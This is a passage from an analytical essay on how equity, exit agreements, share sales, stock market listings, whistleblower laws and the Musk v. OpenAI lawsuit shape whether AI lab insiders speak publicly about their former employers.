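Anthropic has also used non-disparagement promises. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had included them, but that the company had never tied them to vested equity and had stopped using them routinely. He added that anyone who had signed one was free to say so and to raise concerns about safety. An employee who refused to sign would have lost severance pay, which is usually worth much less than years of vested shares.

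Google DeepMind's known restriction is on working for competitors. Some of its UK staff have had non-competes of up to a year, during which the company keeps paying them. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research leader who had moved to Microsoft, complained publicly in 2025 that people there kept asking him how to escape these terms. Someone still drawing a salary from a former employer has a reason to wait until the payments end before criticizing it, even though a non-compete doesn't forbid criticism. California voids nearly all non-competes, so labs can't use them the same way in San Francisco. A former employee of both OpenAI and Alphabet, Google's parent company, commented on the LessWrong post that Alphabet required a "way more normal" promise not to poach staff, which had an end date.

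In March 2025 an arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director at Facebook, to stop promoting her memoir because of a non-disparagement clause in her 2017 severance agreement. She did not work on AI models, but the case shows that Meta, Facebook's owner, is willing to enforce such a clause years after an employee leaves. Much less is public about exit terms at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

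### What it costs to speak

A simple formula separates the financial risks. The cost of speaking at time t is

U(t) + p(t) × H(t)

where U is the unvested equity that a person loses by leaving, H is the person's unsold equity, and p is the chance that speaking costs them H. For someone who has already left, U is zero.

Suppose a researcher has an equity grant worth $2.4 million that vests evenly over four years. After two and a half years, $1.5 million has vested and $0.9 million has not. The researcher has sold none of the vested equity. Suppose also that the chance of losing it was 50% under the old exit papers and 5% after OpenAI withdrew them. Both percentages are invented, since nobody outside OpenAI knows what it would have done.

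| Situation | U | p × H | Cost of speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2024, quits in order to speak | $900,000 | 50% of $1.5 million | $1,650,000 |
| After May 2024, quits in order to speak | $900,000 | 5% of $1.5 million | $975,000 |
| Before May 2024, has already left | $0 | 50% of $1.5 million | $750,000 |
| After May 2024, has already left | $0 | 5% of $1.5 million | $75,000 |

On these numbers, the withdrawal cut the cost by 90% for someone who had already left, but by only about 40% for someone who had to quit first. Most of the second person's cost is unvested equity, which no change to the exit papers could protect.

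A lower p also gives researchers who are still employed more reason to wait before speaking. Each month a researcher stays, another $50,000 vests. When p is 50%, speaking would forfeit an expected half of that money, so waiting a month lowers the cost of speaking by only $25,000. When p is 5%, waiting a month lowers it by $47,500. OpenAI's concession therefore lowered the cost of speaking at every date but nearly doubled the monthly reward for waiting.

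Deterrence depends on the p people believe, not the true p. Kokotajlo talked about his equity as already gone, which implies a p close to 100% and a cost of about $2 million. Beth Barnes, who leads research at METR, had signed the same kind of agreement. She wrote in the comments on the LessWrong post that she was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity or stop her from selling it, so her p was zero. She had also assumed that the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She had since sold all her OpenAI equity to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, which brought H to zero as well.

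When Jacob Coxon spoke out in 2026, he had no vested Anthropic shares that anyone could threaten. He had left two months before his first vesting date, when about an eighth of his grant would have vested if it ran for four years. He said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" Anthropic's valuation.

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months. Early the next morning, he posted on X that the frontier labs were overvalued and that former colleagues should sell shares if they could. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ho held about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, a large part of his net worth, which he could not sell until after a stock market listing and the lock-up. Under the formula, his cost is $35,000 with p at 5%, and would have been $350,000 with p at 50%.

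The formula also leaves out the effect that Ho's argument could have on the share price. He argued that his own shares were worth less than people thought, and if enough investors had agreed, he would have lost money without any retaliation from OpenAI. A 5% fall in the price would have cost him the same $35,000. But he had a modest business interest in making the argument. He had just started a company to sell training data to the labs, and his case against their valuations was also a case for the kind of data he planned to sell.

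### Did more people speak once the threat had gone?

The release of May 2024 comes close to a natural experiment for people who had already left OpenAI, because it lowered only p. They had no unvested equity to lose, and they held the same unsold equity on 24 May as on 22 May.

Few of the people released from their exit agreements on 23 May spoke out. Seven former OpenAI employees signed *A Right to Warn* twelve days later, but one of them, Kokotajlo, had never accepted the agreement, so the release could have freed at most six. That is a little over 1% of the 500 or more people who may have signed exit agreements. The release may have had little to do with even those six signing the letter, because a joint letter takes time to organise and the work had probably begun before 23 May.

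A count over a longer period fits the theory better, though it relies on the earlier table, which is hand-picked. Among the OpenAI insiders in it who gave a public account of their own, only Leike spoke before the release, and seven entries came after it. But OpenAI also hired a great many people in those years, and newspapers became much more interested in what departing employees had to say. Leike's posts don't fit the theory well either, because he criticised the company on the day Piper's first story came out, six days before OpenAI promised that nobody would lose their equity for speaking.

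Hilton, a former employee bound by one of these agreements until the release, thought that some former staff were still silent because they were taking their time, that most did not want to be part of a public controversy, and that most weren't inclined to criticise a former employer anyway. He also mentioned the remaining legal ambiguity and the other ways a company could retaliate.

Barnes listed three forces that she thought did most to hold back safety criticism of labs. She put confidentiality agreements first because they cover anything a person saw on the inside, so a non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information. Second was the labs' informal power, since they can become less willing to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. Third, many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than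 campaigners. None of these forces depends on the critic's unsold equity, so all three would remain if p fell.

Participants in simeon_c's thread disagreed about how restrictive confidentiality agreements are. One had signed several with OpenAI, for a month's work, an event and a talk, and considered them reasonable because they did not cover information learned in other ways. Another had met many former full-time staff who found the terms so hard to interpret that they shared almost nothing about the company. Both could be right, because a visiting speaker's agreement is unlikely to be as broad as an employee's.

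The financial threat probably silenced some people, particularly those whose equity was most of what they owned. But removing it didn't lead to many new accounts, which suggests that money wasn't the main reason people stayed quiet.

### Two studies from other industries

Research on ordinary companies gives the financial explanation more support. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2016) examines US companies accused of misstating their accounts. These companies gave ordinary staff more stock options during the period of misreporting than comparable companies did. Among the accused companies, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

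A stock option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, so it gains value only if the share price rises above that price. An employee who exposes false accounts can expect the share price to drop and the options to lose much of their value, even if the employer makes no threat. Ho risked this loss, and it suggests that equity can keep people quiet even where p is zero.

The finding applies only partly to AI labs. It is a correlation, and companies that grant more options may differ in other ways that affect whistleblowing. False financial reporting is also clearly illegal and usually lowers the share price sharply when it is exposed, whereas a warning that a lab is careless about safety may barely affect the price. Coxon's post reached a huge audience, and ten weeks later Anthropic still went ahead with its listing. Nearly everyone at a frontier lab holds equity, so researchers can't easily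 compare those who have a stake with those who don't.

In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr studied contracts instead of equity. California, Illinois and New Jersey had passed laws that stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work, such as sexual harassment. They compared reviews on Glassdoor, where workers rate their employers anonymously, before and after the laws, using states without such laws as a benchmark. Reviews became more negative where the laws had narrowed the agreements.

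The study's setting is closer to what happened at OpenAI, since a rule about speech changed while jobs and pay stayed much the same. It is also better evidence of cause, because the laws applied to all employers in the state, not only to those with something to hide. But a Glassdoor review is short and anonymous, and it carries little risk for the writer. A former safety researcher who describes a particular decision is easy to identify even without a name, because perhaps only a dozen people were in the room. The laws also dealt with unlawful conduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal. I expect the study's findings to apply better to anonymous complaints and leaks from labs than to signed essays.

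### What the law protects in December 2026

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, provides the most direct protection. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law bars developers of the largest models from using a contract or a threat to stop certain employees from reporting dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

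The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it would not cover a product engineer such as Calvin French-Owen. Once a covered employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This rule can matter a great deal when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) describes such a disagreement between OpenAI and its three former researchers.

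Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people who report AI security weaknesses or legal violations to the federal government, to Congress or within their company, and stop employers from making staff sign those rights away. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

European Union rules go further, because they can protect public statements. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Someone who reports a breach to the authorities and gets no proper response within the set period, normally three months, may go public and keep the protection. So may someone who reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities would probably do nothing. However, the breach must be one of EU law, and most frontier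 lab staff work in California. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where UK law voids contract terms that would prevent a protected disclosure. UK law protects disclosures to the press only on strict conditions, one of which is usually that the person isn't acting for personal gain.

These protections do little to help readers learn what happened inside an American lab. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, so a report to the attorney general normally isn't made public. The attorney general must publish a yearly summary from 2027, but it will contain only anonymous, aggregated information. Nolan argued after the October dismissals that the labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, and confidential reporting does not change that.

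The subject matter is also narrow. *A Right to Warn* pointed out in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks in question were not yet regulated. Sutskever's complaint about Altman concerned honesty towards colleagues and the board. It's difficult to see how that would count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, even if he had taken it to the attorney general the same week.

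A former employee in San Francisco who publishes confidential details of a safety test therefore has little legal protection and depends largely on the company's reluctance to sue. That reluctance may be strong. Barnes thought it would be "totally against OpenAI's interests" to sue someone over reasonable criticism about safety.

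## Tender offers and stock market listings

Beth Barnes could criticise OpenAI without fearing for her shares because she had already sold them all. Former staff of a private lab can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, so its rules on who may sell, and how much, affect who can criticise it without risking money.

### How a company-run sale works

The company first agrees a price with the buyers, usually starting from its latest funding round. Wilson reports that OpenAI planned its 2026 sale around the $730 billion valuation investors had given it in March, excluding the money they were investing. The price can also exceed the one set in the last round. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer were negotiating to buy employees' shares at a $500 billion valuation, although SoftBank's own funding round valued OpenAI at $300 billion.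 Employees don't negotiate individually and can either accept the price or keep their shares.

The company also decides which shares qualify. When SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI equity in late 2024, sellers had until 24 December to decide and could offer only units granted more than two years earlier, according to Fortune (2024). An engineer who joined in October 2022 and received a new grant every October could therefore sell from the first grant but not the next two, and someone who joined in 2023 could sell nothing.

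Each seller also faces a cap. OpenAI raised its cap from $10 million to $30 million for the October 2025 sale because investors asked it to, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. About 75 of the 600 or more sellers reached the new cap. Those 75 received about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and the others averaged a little over $8 million each. A cap matters most to the largest holders. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires* puts Greg Brockman's stake at about $30 billion, so a sale at the cap would be about a thousandth of his stake.

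### The dispute of June 2024

OpenAI's documents also allowed it to exclude people from tender offers. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars in shares* (11 June 2024) quotes an exit agreement under which departing employees who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Those who did sign still had to comply with company policies, "as determined by OpenAI", if they wanted to sell. A former employee could therefore keep every vested unit, as Altman had promised, but be unable to sell any of them.

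The documents sorted sellers into three groups. Current staff sold first, and former staff typically sold months later. In at least two sales, each current employee could sell up to $10 million and each former employee up to $2 million. People who had moved to competitors could not join an official tender and had to deal directly with OpenAI or with buyers it had approved.

OpenAI said the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same tender. In the past this had included unannounced details of its deals with Microsoft, which it did not want competitors' employees to see. It said it dealt with current staff first to avoid delaying them, and to learn how much they wanted to sell before it committed to terms for former staff. These reasons explain the wait for former staff better than they explain their lower cap.

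Former staff worried even more about a clause that let the company buy back their units at "fair market value" whenever it chose. For each grant, they had sent the US tax authority a document stating that its fair market value was $0, and some asked OpenAI whether it could now take back their units for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at $0. It also told CNBC that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the same price, "regardless of where they work or what they signed at departure". It did not mention the different caps and dates. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, thought OpenAI was "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so.

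OpenAI gave way on most of these points within two weeks. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) describes a new document in which OpenAI set the same limit for all sellers, let people who worked for competitors take part, and promised not to enforce the buyback clause. In December 2024, Fortune noted that even Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic might now be able to sell any OpenAI shares they still owned.

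Current staff kept priority when people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy. For example, if investors agreed to buy $1 billion of shares, and current staff offered $800 million and former staff $400 million, current staff would sell all of theirs and former staff would sell half.

### The known sales

Investors in OpenAI's 2023 share sale paid a price that valued the company at roughly $27 billion, according to The Information. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that OpenAI had planned its next sale for later in 2023 but didn't complete it until February 2024. Anthropic first bought back staff shares in May 2025 and was working on a larger sale by early February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026).

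| When | Lab | Buyer | Valuation | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | OpenAI | Not public | Not public | Not public | CNBC |
| April to June 2023 | OpenAI | Investors | About $27 billion | Not public | CNBC, The Information |
| November 2023 to March 2024 | OpenAI | Group led by Thrive Capital | $86 billion | Not public | CNBC, Bloomberg |
| December 2024 | OpenAI | SoftBank | $157 billion | Up to $1.6 billion | Fortune |
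| May 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | About $58 billion | Not public | Wilson |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | The Decoder, Fortune |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic | Investors | At least $350 billion | Under $6 billion | Bloomberg, earlier section |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI | $852 billion | About $7 billion | Earlier section |

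The list is incomplete. The Information counted at least eight OpenAI sales by June 2026, but only five of the dated sales on the list fall before then. Some of the missing sales may be the separate, later rounds for former staff.

The October 2025 sale accounts for roughly 70% of the $9 billion or more that OpenAI's staff had received by June 2026. Most of the cash therefore came too late to have given financial independence to anyone who spoke in 2024 or early 2025.

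### Two opposed predictions

A share sale could make insiders more willing to speak, because the company can't take back cash they have already received. If so, insider accounts should cluster in the weeks after each sale. But a sale could also change little or make insiders more cautious, because most sellers keep part of their stake, and that part may grow in value.

A former employee who holds $2 million of equity and sells half has $1 million in cash and $1 million in shares. If the company's value then triples, the shares are worth $3 million, so the former employee has more at risk than before the sale. If speaking carries a 5% chance of losing the shares, its expected cost has risen from $100,000 to $150,000.

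The sale has improved the leaver's worst case, though, because losing the stake would now leave them with $1 million instead of nothing. Whether they feel freer depends on whether they care more about what they could lose or what they would have left.

Someone who sells a fraction s of a stake ends up with more at risk than at the start if the share price rises by a factor of more than 1/(1 − s). For someone who sells half, that factor is 2. OpenAI's valuation rose by a factor of about 3.2 between the sales of December 2024 and October 2025, although the share price rose by less if the company issued new shares in between. If the share price rose by the full 3.2 times, a seller would have had to sell nearly 70% of the stake to keep the amount at risk from growing, and the cap or the two-year rule could prevent that.

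Until June 2024, OpenAI could exclude anyone it considered in breach of its policies from its share sales, which it told staff it would try to hold roughly every year. Even someone who had just sold the maximum therefore had a reason to keep quiet for another year.

Some people reduce their stake by giving shares away. Field reports in *OpenAI Allows Employees to Donate Equity to Charity After Policy Change* that OpenAI once offered this option only to current staff but later opened it to former staff. Several sellers in October 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, which are accounts for charitable giving. Someone who has donated all their shares can no longer personally lose money on them, although a charity might.

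### Sale dates against account dates

Ten OpenAI accounts since April 2024 have usable dates. Eight are discussed above, and the other two are from April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that on 11 April twelve former employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit that accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Goldman (2025) reported that on 23 April nine former employees joined other experts in urging the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring. The comparison leaves out Sutskever's deposition because its date depended on a lawsuit.

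In the table, "yes" means the account came out in one of the three calendar months after the month the latest dated sale ended.

| Account | Date | Latest dated sale ended | Within three months? | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike | 17 May 2024 | March 2024 | Yes | His resignation |
| *A Right to Warn* | 4 June 2024 | March 2024 | Yes | OpenAI had just withdrawn its exit terms |
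| Brundage | 23 October 2024 | March 2024 | No | His resignation |
| Balaji | 23 October 2024 | March 2024 | No | Copyright disputes over AI training |
| Adler | 27 January 2025 | December 2024 | Yes | He had left a few months before |
| Brief by twelve former employees | 11 April 2025 | December 2024 | No | Musk's lawsuit |
| Letter with nine former employees | 23 April 2025 | December 2024 | No | OpenAI's planned restructuring |
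| French-Owen | 15 July 2025 | December 2024 | No | He had left three weeks before |
| Hitzig | 11 February 2026 | October 2025 | No | Advertisements in ChatGPT |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | 8 October 2026 | August 2026 | Yes | Their dismissal |

Four of the ten accounts fall within three months of a sale. Those windows cover about 34% of the period from April 2024 to 8 October 2026, so three or four accounts would fall inside them if the dates were random. By this measure, the accounts do not visibly cluster around sales.

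The cash theory looks better with a four-month window, which includes both April 2025 documents and Hitzig's essay. Seven of the ten accounts then fall inside the window, compared with about 4.4 expected by chance. Random dates would produce seven or more about one time in eleven. But the two April documents are hardly independent, because both concerned OpenAI's move away from nonprofit control, and counting them as one raises that chance to about one in seven. A window that fits is also easy to find after looking at the dates.

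Three of the ten accounts are not fair tests. Under the two-year rule, French-Owen and Hitzig had joined too recently to take part in the sale before they spoke, and OpenAI fired Korbak and his colleagues, so they did not choose when they left. Of the other seven accounts, three fall within three months of a sale, compared with 2.4 expected by chance. With so few cases, finding the date of even one missing sale could change the result.

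Adler fits the cash theory best. He had worked at OpenAI for four years, so he could probably sell shares in December 2024, and he posted about a month after the deadline. Nothing public shows whether he sold. Brundage fits the theory worst, since he had been there for more than six years and published his criticism two months before the deadline.

There is even less to compare at Anthropic. Sharma published his letter less than a week after Bloomberg reported the planned 2026 sale, probably before anyone had received money from it. Coxon had no Anthropic shares to sell.

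Google DeepMind is a useful comparison because its staff don't depend on company-run share sales. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Google and Meta have given AI researchers equity that they can sometimes turn into cash within months. If a lack of cash were the main obstacle, DeepMind staff should have been speaking out more readily than OpenAI's for years, but few of the known accounts come from them, and most of those date from 2026. Neel Nanda's signature on *A Right to Warn* gives the cash explanation some support. He signed by name while working at DeepMind, whereas the four signers then employed by OpenAI stayed anonymous (CNBC, 2024). But this is only one signature, and the letter was mostly about OpenAI's conduct, not DeepMind's.

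### Andrew Ho's advice to sell

In July 2026, Andrew Ho advised former OpenAI colleagues to sell in a tender offer rather than wait for a listing. He could not do so himself because he had joined in late 2025, and the two-year rule used in earlier sales would have barred him from selling his roughly $700,000 of equity until late 2027.

*OpenAI前员工刚跑路就喊话* (闻乐, 2026) reports Ho's argument that private investors will accept years of losses for the sake of a distant AGI, but stock market investors want profits. Ho also argued that staff would have to wait out a lock-up of several months, and that many would sell at once when it ended, pushing the price down.

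Ho backed this with a rough calculation. A company worth $1 trillion at 20 times its annual profit must earn $50 billion a year. He assumed that a lab could keep 80% of its revenue after the direct costs of running its models, and estimated that it would need $100 billion to $200 billion in revenue. He doubted that a lab could turn so much of that revenue into profit, because a lab that stops spending on its next model soon loses its lead. He thought the labs' valuations were unlikely to double and could quite easily halve.

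Within weeks of Ho's posts, OpenAI bought back about $7 billion of staff shares, so many of the people he was addressing could soon choose whether to sell. His posts are not in the table because he criticised a valuation, not the company's conduct. Even so, they cast doubt on the idea that unsold equity reliably keeps people quiet.

### Where the listings stand in December 2026

Anthropic confidentially sent a draft filing to the SEC on 1 June 2026. OpenAI followed on 8 June, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI files for IPO after Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic made its Form S-1 public on 26 October and priced its shares at $83. MarketWatch reported that the shares opened at $111.50 on 18 November and closed two days later at $88.30, about a fifth lower.

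Anthropic's staff could sell a small share of their holdings on the first day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that the filing capped these sales at 10% of the locked-up securities held by staff and the other eligible holders combined. If the cap applied evenly, an employee with 10,000 vested shares could sell 1,000, worth about $88,000 at that Friday's price. The other 9,000, worth about $795,000, would remain locked up.

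OpenAI's staff still have no date for a stock market listing. Sarah Friar, the finance chief, told them in August that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Brockman said on 4 November that the company expected to be ready in 2027. By 1 December it was aiming for the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). If it listed in June with a traditional six-month lock-up, staff could first sell on the market in December 2027.

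OpenAI was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion but found too little interest, which fits Ho's doubts. The lower target is still well above the $852 billion valuation used in the August sale, so colleagues who took his advice may regret it.

### What a listing changes

US law restricts what a company may say to promote its shares before an offering, so that investors rely on the prospectus instead of publicity. When Anthropic (2026) announced its draft filing, it gave no price or number of shares and cited Rule 135, which allows a company to announce a planned offering if it gives only a few basic facts. These limits apply to the company and people who speak for it. They don't stop a former employee from criticising it, as Coxon did in September, between Anthropic's draft and its public filing.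 They also didn't keep Dario Amodei from signing *Pacing the Frontier* in July. But company lawyers often tell current staff to say nothing about the business before a listing, so some current employees may give their accounts later than they otherwise would.

Once listed, a company must publish audited annual accounts, quarterly results, prompt notices of certain major events and a description of the main risks to its business. It has no general duty to publish internal disagreements about safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the filing only briefly mentioned existential risk, the danger that AI could wipe out humanity, and thought Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Readers who want to know how a lab handled a particular safety decision will still need insiders' accounts.

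Directors and senior officers of a listed company must report their share trades, normally within two business days. Readers will be able to check whether an executive sold shares before speaking, but not whether an ordinary researcher did.

Insider trading law makes it risky for a researcher to sell shares and later reveal an unpublished fact that would move the price, because the sale may have been illegal if the researcher already knew the fact. Anthropic reportedly considered requiring all staff to sell on preset schedules, which would fix their sale dates well before they knew what they might want to say.

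If cash frees people to speak, more accounts from Anthropic should follow the lock-up releases that begin on 15 December, and most accounts from OpenAI's staff should not appear until late 2027. If the remaining stake keeps people quiet, little should change at Anthropic until the last shares are released, about a year after the listing. If people stay quiet because they fear exclusion from company-run sales, former employees should feel free to speak once their shares are no longer locked up, even if they don't sell, because they then need only a broker to do so.

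Anthropic's first releases are two or three weeks apart, so almost any account published this winter will come soon after one of them. Comparing the number of accounts published in 2027 with the number in 2026 would be a fairer test. It would still be rough, because Anthropic's workforce and the press's interest in the company will also have changed.

A listing can also lead to accounts that insiders are compelled to give. If Anthropic's share price falls sharply after bad news, shareholders may sue over what the company told them, and their lawyers may then question its staff under oath.

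## Lawsuits and sworn testimony

Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, the same month OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares. A federal court's timetable fixed the date of the questioning, so the timing is not evidence that the share sale prompted his account.

### How the case reached trial

Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. He dropped that case in June and sued again in federal court. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) dates the new complaint to 5 August 2024 and an expanded version to 14 November.

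Musk argued that his donations of about $38 million had created a charitable trust, which would require OpenAI to use the money for the purpose he gave it for. He asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company during the case. She refused in March 2025 because whether any such trust existed was "a toss-up", but she offered an early trial of that question in view of the public interest. She did not expect the whole case to be ready until 2027 or 2028, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The trial eventually covered three of Musk's dozens of claims. If she had kept them all together, the witnesses would probably have testified at least a year later, for reasons unrelated to their shares or contracts.

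The case also led people to speak voluntarily. On 11 April 2025, about five weeks after the judge's order, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief, in which outsiders to a case offer the judge information or argument. The twelve, who included Adler, Hilton, Kokotajlo and Saunders, argued that the nonprofit had to stay in control and that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to attract recruits and reassure staff. The lawsuit explains their timing better than the share sale that had ended almost four months earlier.

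Those four, at least, had already given accounts before the brief, so it doesn't change their exit delays. It is also weaker evidence than testimony, since nobody cross-examines the people who sign a brief. OpenAI agreed later that spring to keep the nonprofit in control, though state attorneys general were also examining the plan.

Discovery took up much of 2025. In September a magistrate judge, who handles discovery disputes for the trial judge, ordered OpenAI to hand over planning documents about its restructuring. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running list of reports on the case, notes OpenAI's objection that the documents could influence a future takeover bid by Musk. On 17 October OpenAI (2025) filed a redacted motion for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that is allowed only when the important facts are not in dispute. Pages of Sutskever's deposition were public by early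 November. Gonzalez Rogers refused OpenAI's motion on 15 January 2026, and within days reporters were reading newly unsealed exhibits. The trial opened on 27 April, and more than 20 witnesses testified over eleven days.

### What lawyers can compel and what they leave out

A subpoena orders someone to testify or hand over documents, and a judge can punish a person who ignores it. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former interim chief executive, had given no full account of her own when Musk's lawyers tried to serve one on her. *Musk Accuses OpenAI Ex-Exec Of Subpoena 'Cat And Mouse'* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that process servers and investigators had tried eleven times to deliver it, and that Musk's side said she and her security staff had "stonewalled" them. The magistrate judge let Musk's side send it by Federal Express.

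Murati avoided eleven attempts to deliver a subpoena, so she was unlikely to write an essay voluntarily. Share sales and better exit terms would probably not have persuaded her to speak either, which is why lawsuits matter most for people like her. A subpoena also overrides the mutual non-disparagement clause that probably bound Sutskever.

But the lawyers choose the questions, and they choose them to win. Musk's claims concerned promises about a nonprofit, so the lawyers spent much of their time on the founders' talks of 2017. How OpenAI tested a particular model for danger was relevant only if one side could use it. The court narrowed the subject further:

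- In August 2025 the magistrate judge stopped OpenAI from seeking more documents about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part Meta had played in it.
- A pre-trial order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to mention talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, but not the details or the outcome.
- At trial Gonzalez Rogers barred Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who was Musk's expert witness, from using the word "extinction", because she thought it would prejudice the jury.

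These are sensible ways to run a trial, but they make the transcript a poor guide to what insiders thought mattered most. An insider who cared mainly about extinction could have spent three days on the stand without saying so.

Confidentiality orders also keep some testimony from the public. Near the end of Sutskever's deposition, lawyers for OpenAI and Microsoft objected that Molo had asked about material covered by the case's confidentiality order. Molo withdrew the question. The published text includes Sutskever's reply, "I was not aware", but not the question.

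Testimony from one case can also be disclosed in another. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rebukes OpenAI for failing to produce the exhibits* (2026) describes an order in separate litigation that OpenAI produce four deposition transcripts from Musk's case. OpenAI handed over the transcripts without the exhibits the lawyers had used in questioning. In June 2026 the judge gave it until the next afternoon to produce the exhibits or pay $100 a day. The sum is trivial for OpenAI, but the ruling makes sense, because an answer about "this document" is nearly useless to someone who can't see the document.

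### Greg Brockman's journal

Brockman kept a personal journal in 2017, while OpenAI's founders were arguing about how to pay for their research. They were considering a for-profit company that could raise money from investors. Brockman and Sutskever made one proposal that would have given Musk a bare majority and each of them 11%, but the founders never adopted it.

In an entry from that period, which became the most famous line of the case, Brockman wrote, "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon," and then, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both their ability to choose and "the economics". Fortune (2026) dates the entry to September 2017, but Local News Matters dates the billion-dollar question to August. The Republic quotes another entry from that year, in which he wrote that "maybe we should just flip to a for profit"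 and that making the money "sounds great and all".

Brockman and Altman met Musk on 6 November 2017 and assured him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Brockman's notes about that meeting are more damaging than the line about a billion dollars. He wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit if they did something else three months later, and that going back on the assurance would make them "liars". He could not see them turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight", in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him". He added that it would be wrong, and "pretty morally bankrupt", to "steal the nonprofit" from Musk and convert it without him.

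These notes mattered legally because of what Musk had to prove. A donor normally can't undo a gift because the charity later changes course. Brunson, a legal expert quoted in Fortune, explained that a donor can get around this by showing that someone lied to them at the time of the gift. A journal is one of the few kinds of evidence that show what a person privately intended on a given day eight years earlier.

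At a hearing on 7 January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers said there was "plenty of evidence" for a jury to consider. Her ruling of 15 January quoted the journal. She let the fraud and charitable trust claims against OpenAI proceed, along with a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach of trust, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026). She found only that a jury could reasonably conclude that Brockman had lied, which is all a plaintiff needs to show at that stage.

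Brockman had by then explained the billion-dollar line under oath. *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), written from the unsealed exhibits, reports him as saying that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but that "it definitely mattered". *Highlights musk v altman openai* (techyes.pages.dev) reproduces a longer extract from The Verge, in which he says the primary motivation was whether the founders could achieve the mission.

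Brockman gave a warmer version at trial on 4 May 2026, telling Molo that a billion dollars would have made all the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. Molo pointed out that Brockman's stake, for which he had paid nothing, had reached nearly $30 billion, and asked whether he had given the other $29 billion back to the nonprofit. After some struggle, Brockman conceded that he had not. When his own side questioned him, he argued that the nonprofit had done very well too, with a stake in the company worth as much as $200 billion.

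Brockman's journal shows that he was thinking about money in 2017, and that he knew then that converting without Musk would be dishonest after what they had told him. His testimony alone could not have established either point, because a defendant with $30 billion at stake has a strong incentive to remember the mission and forget the economics, perhaps sincerely. The journal is stronger evidence because he wrote it for himself at the time and included things that made him look bad.

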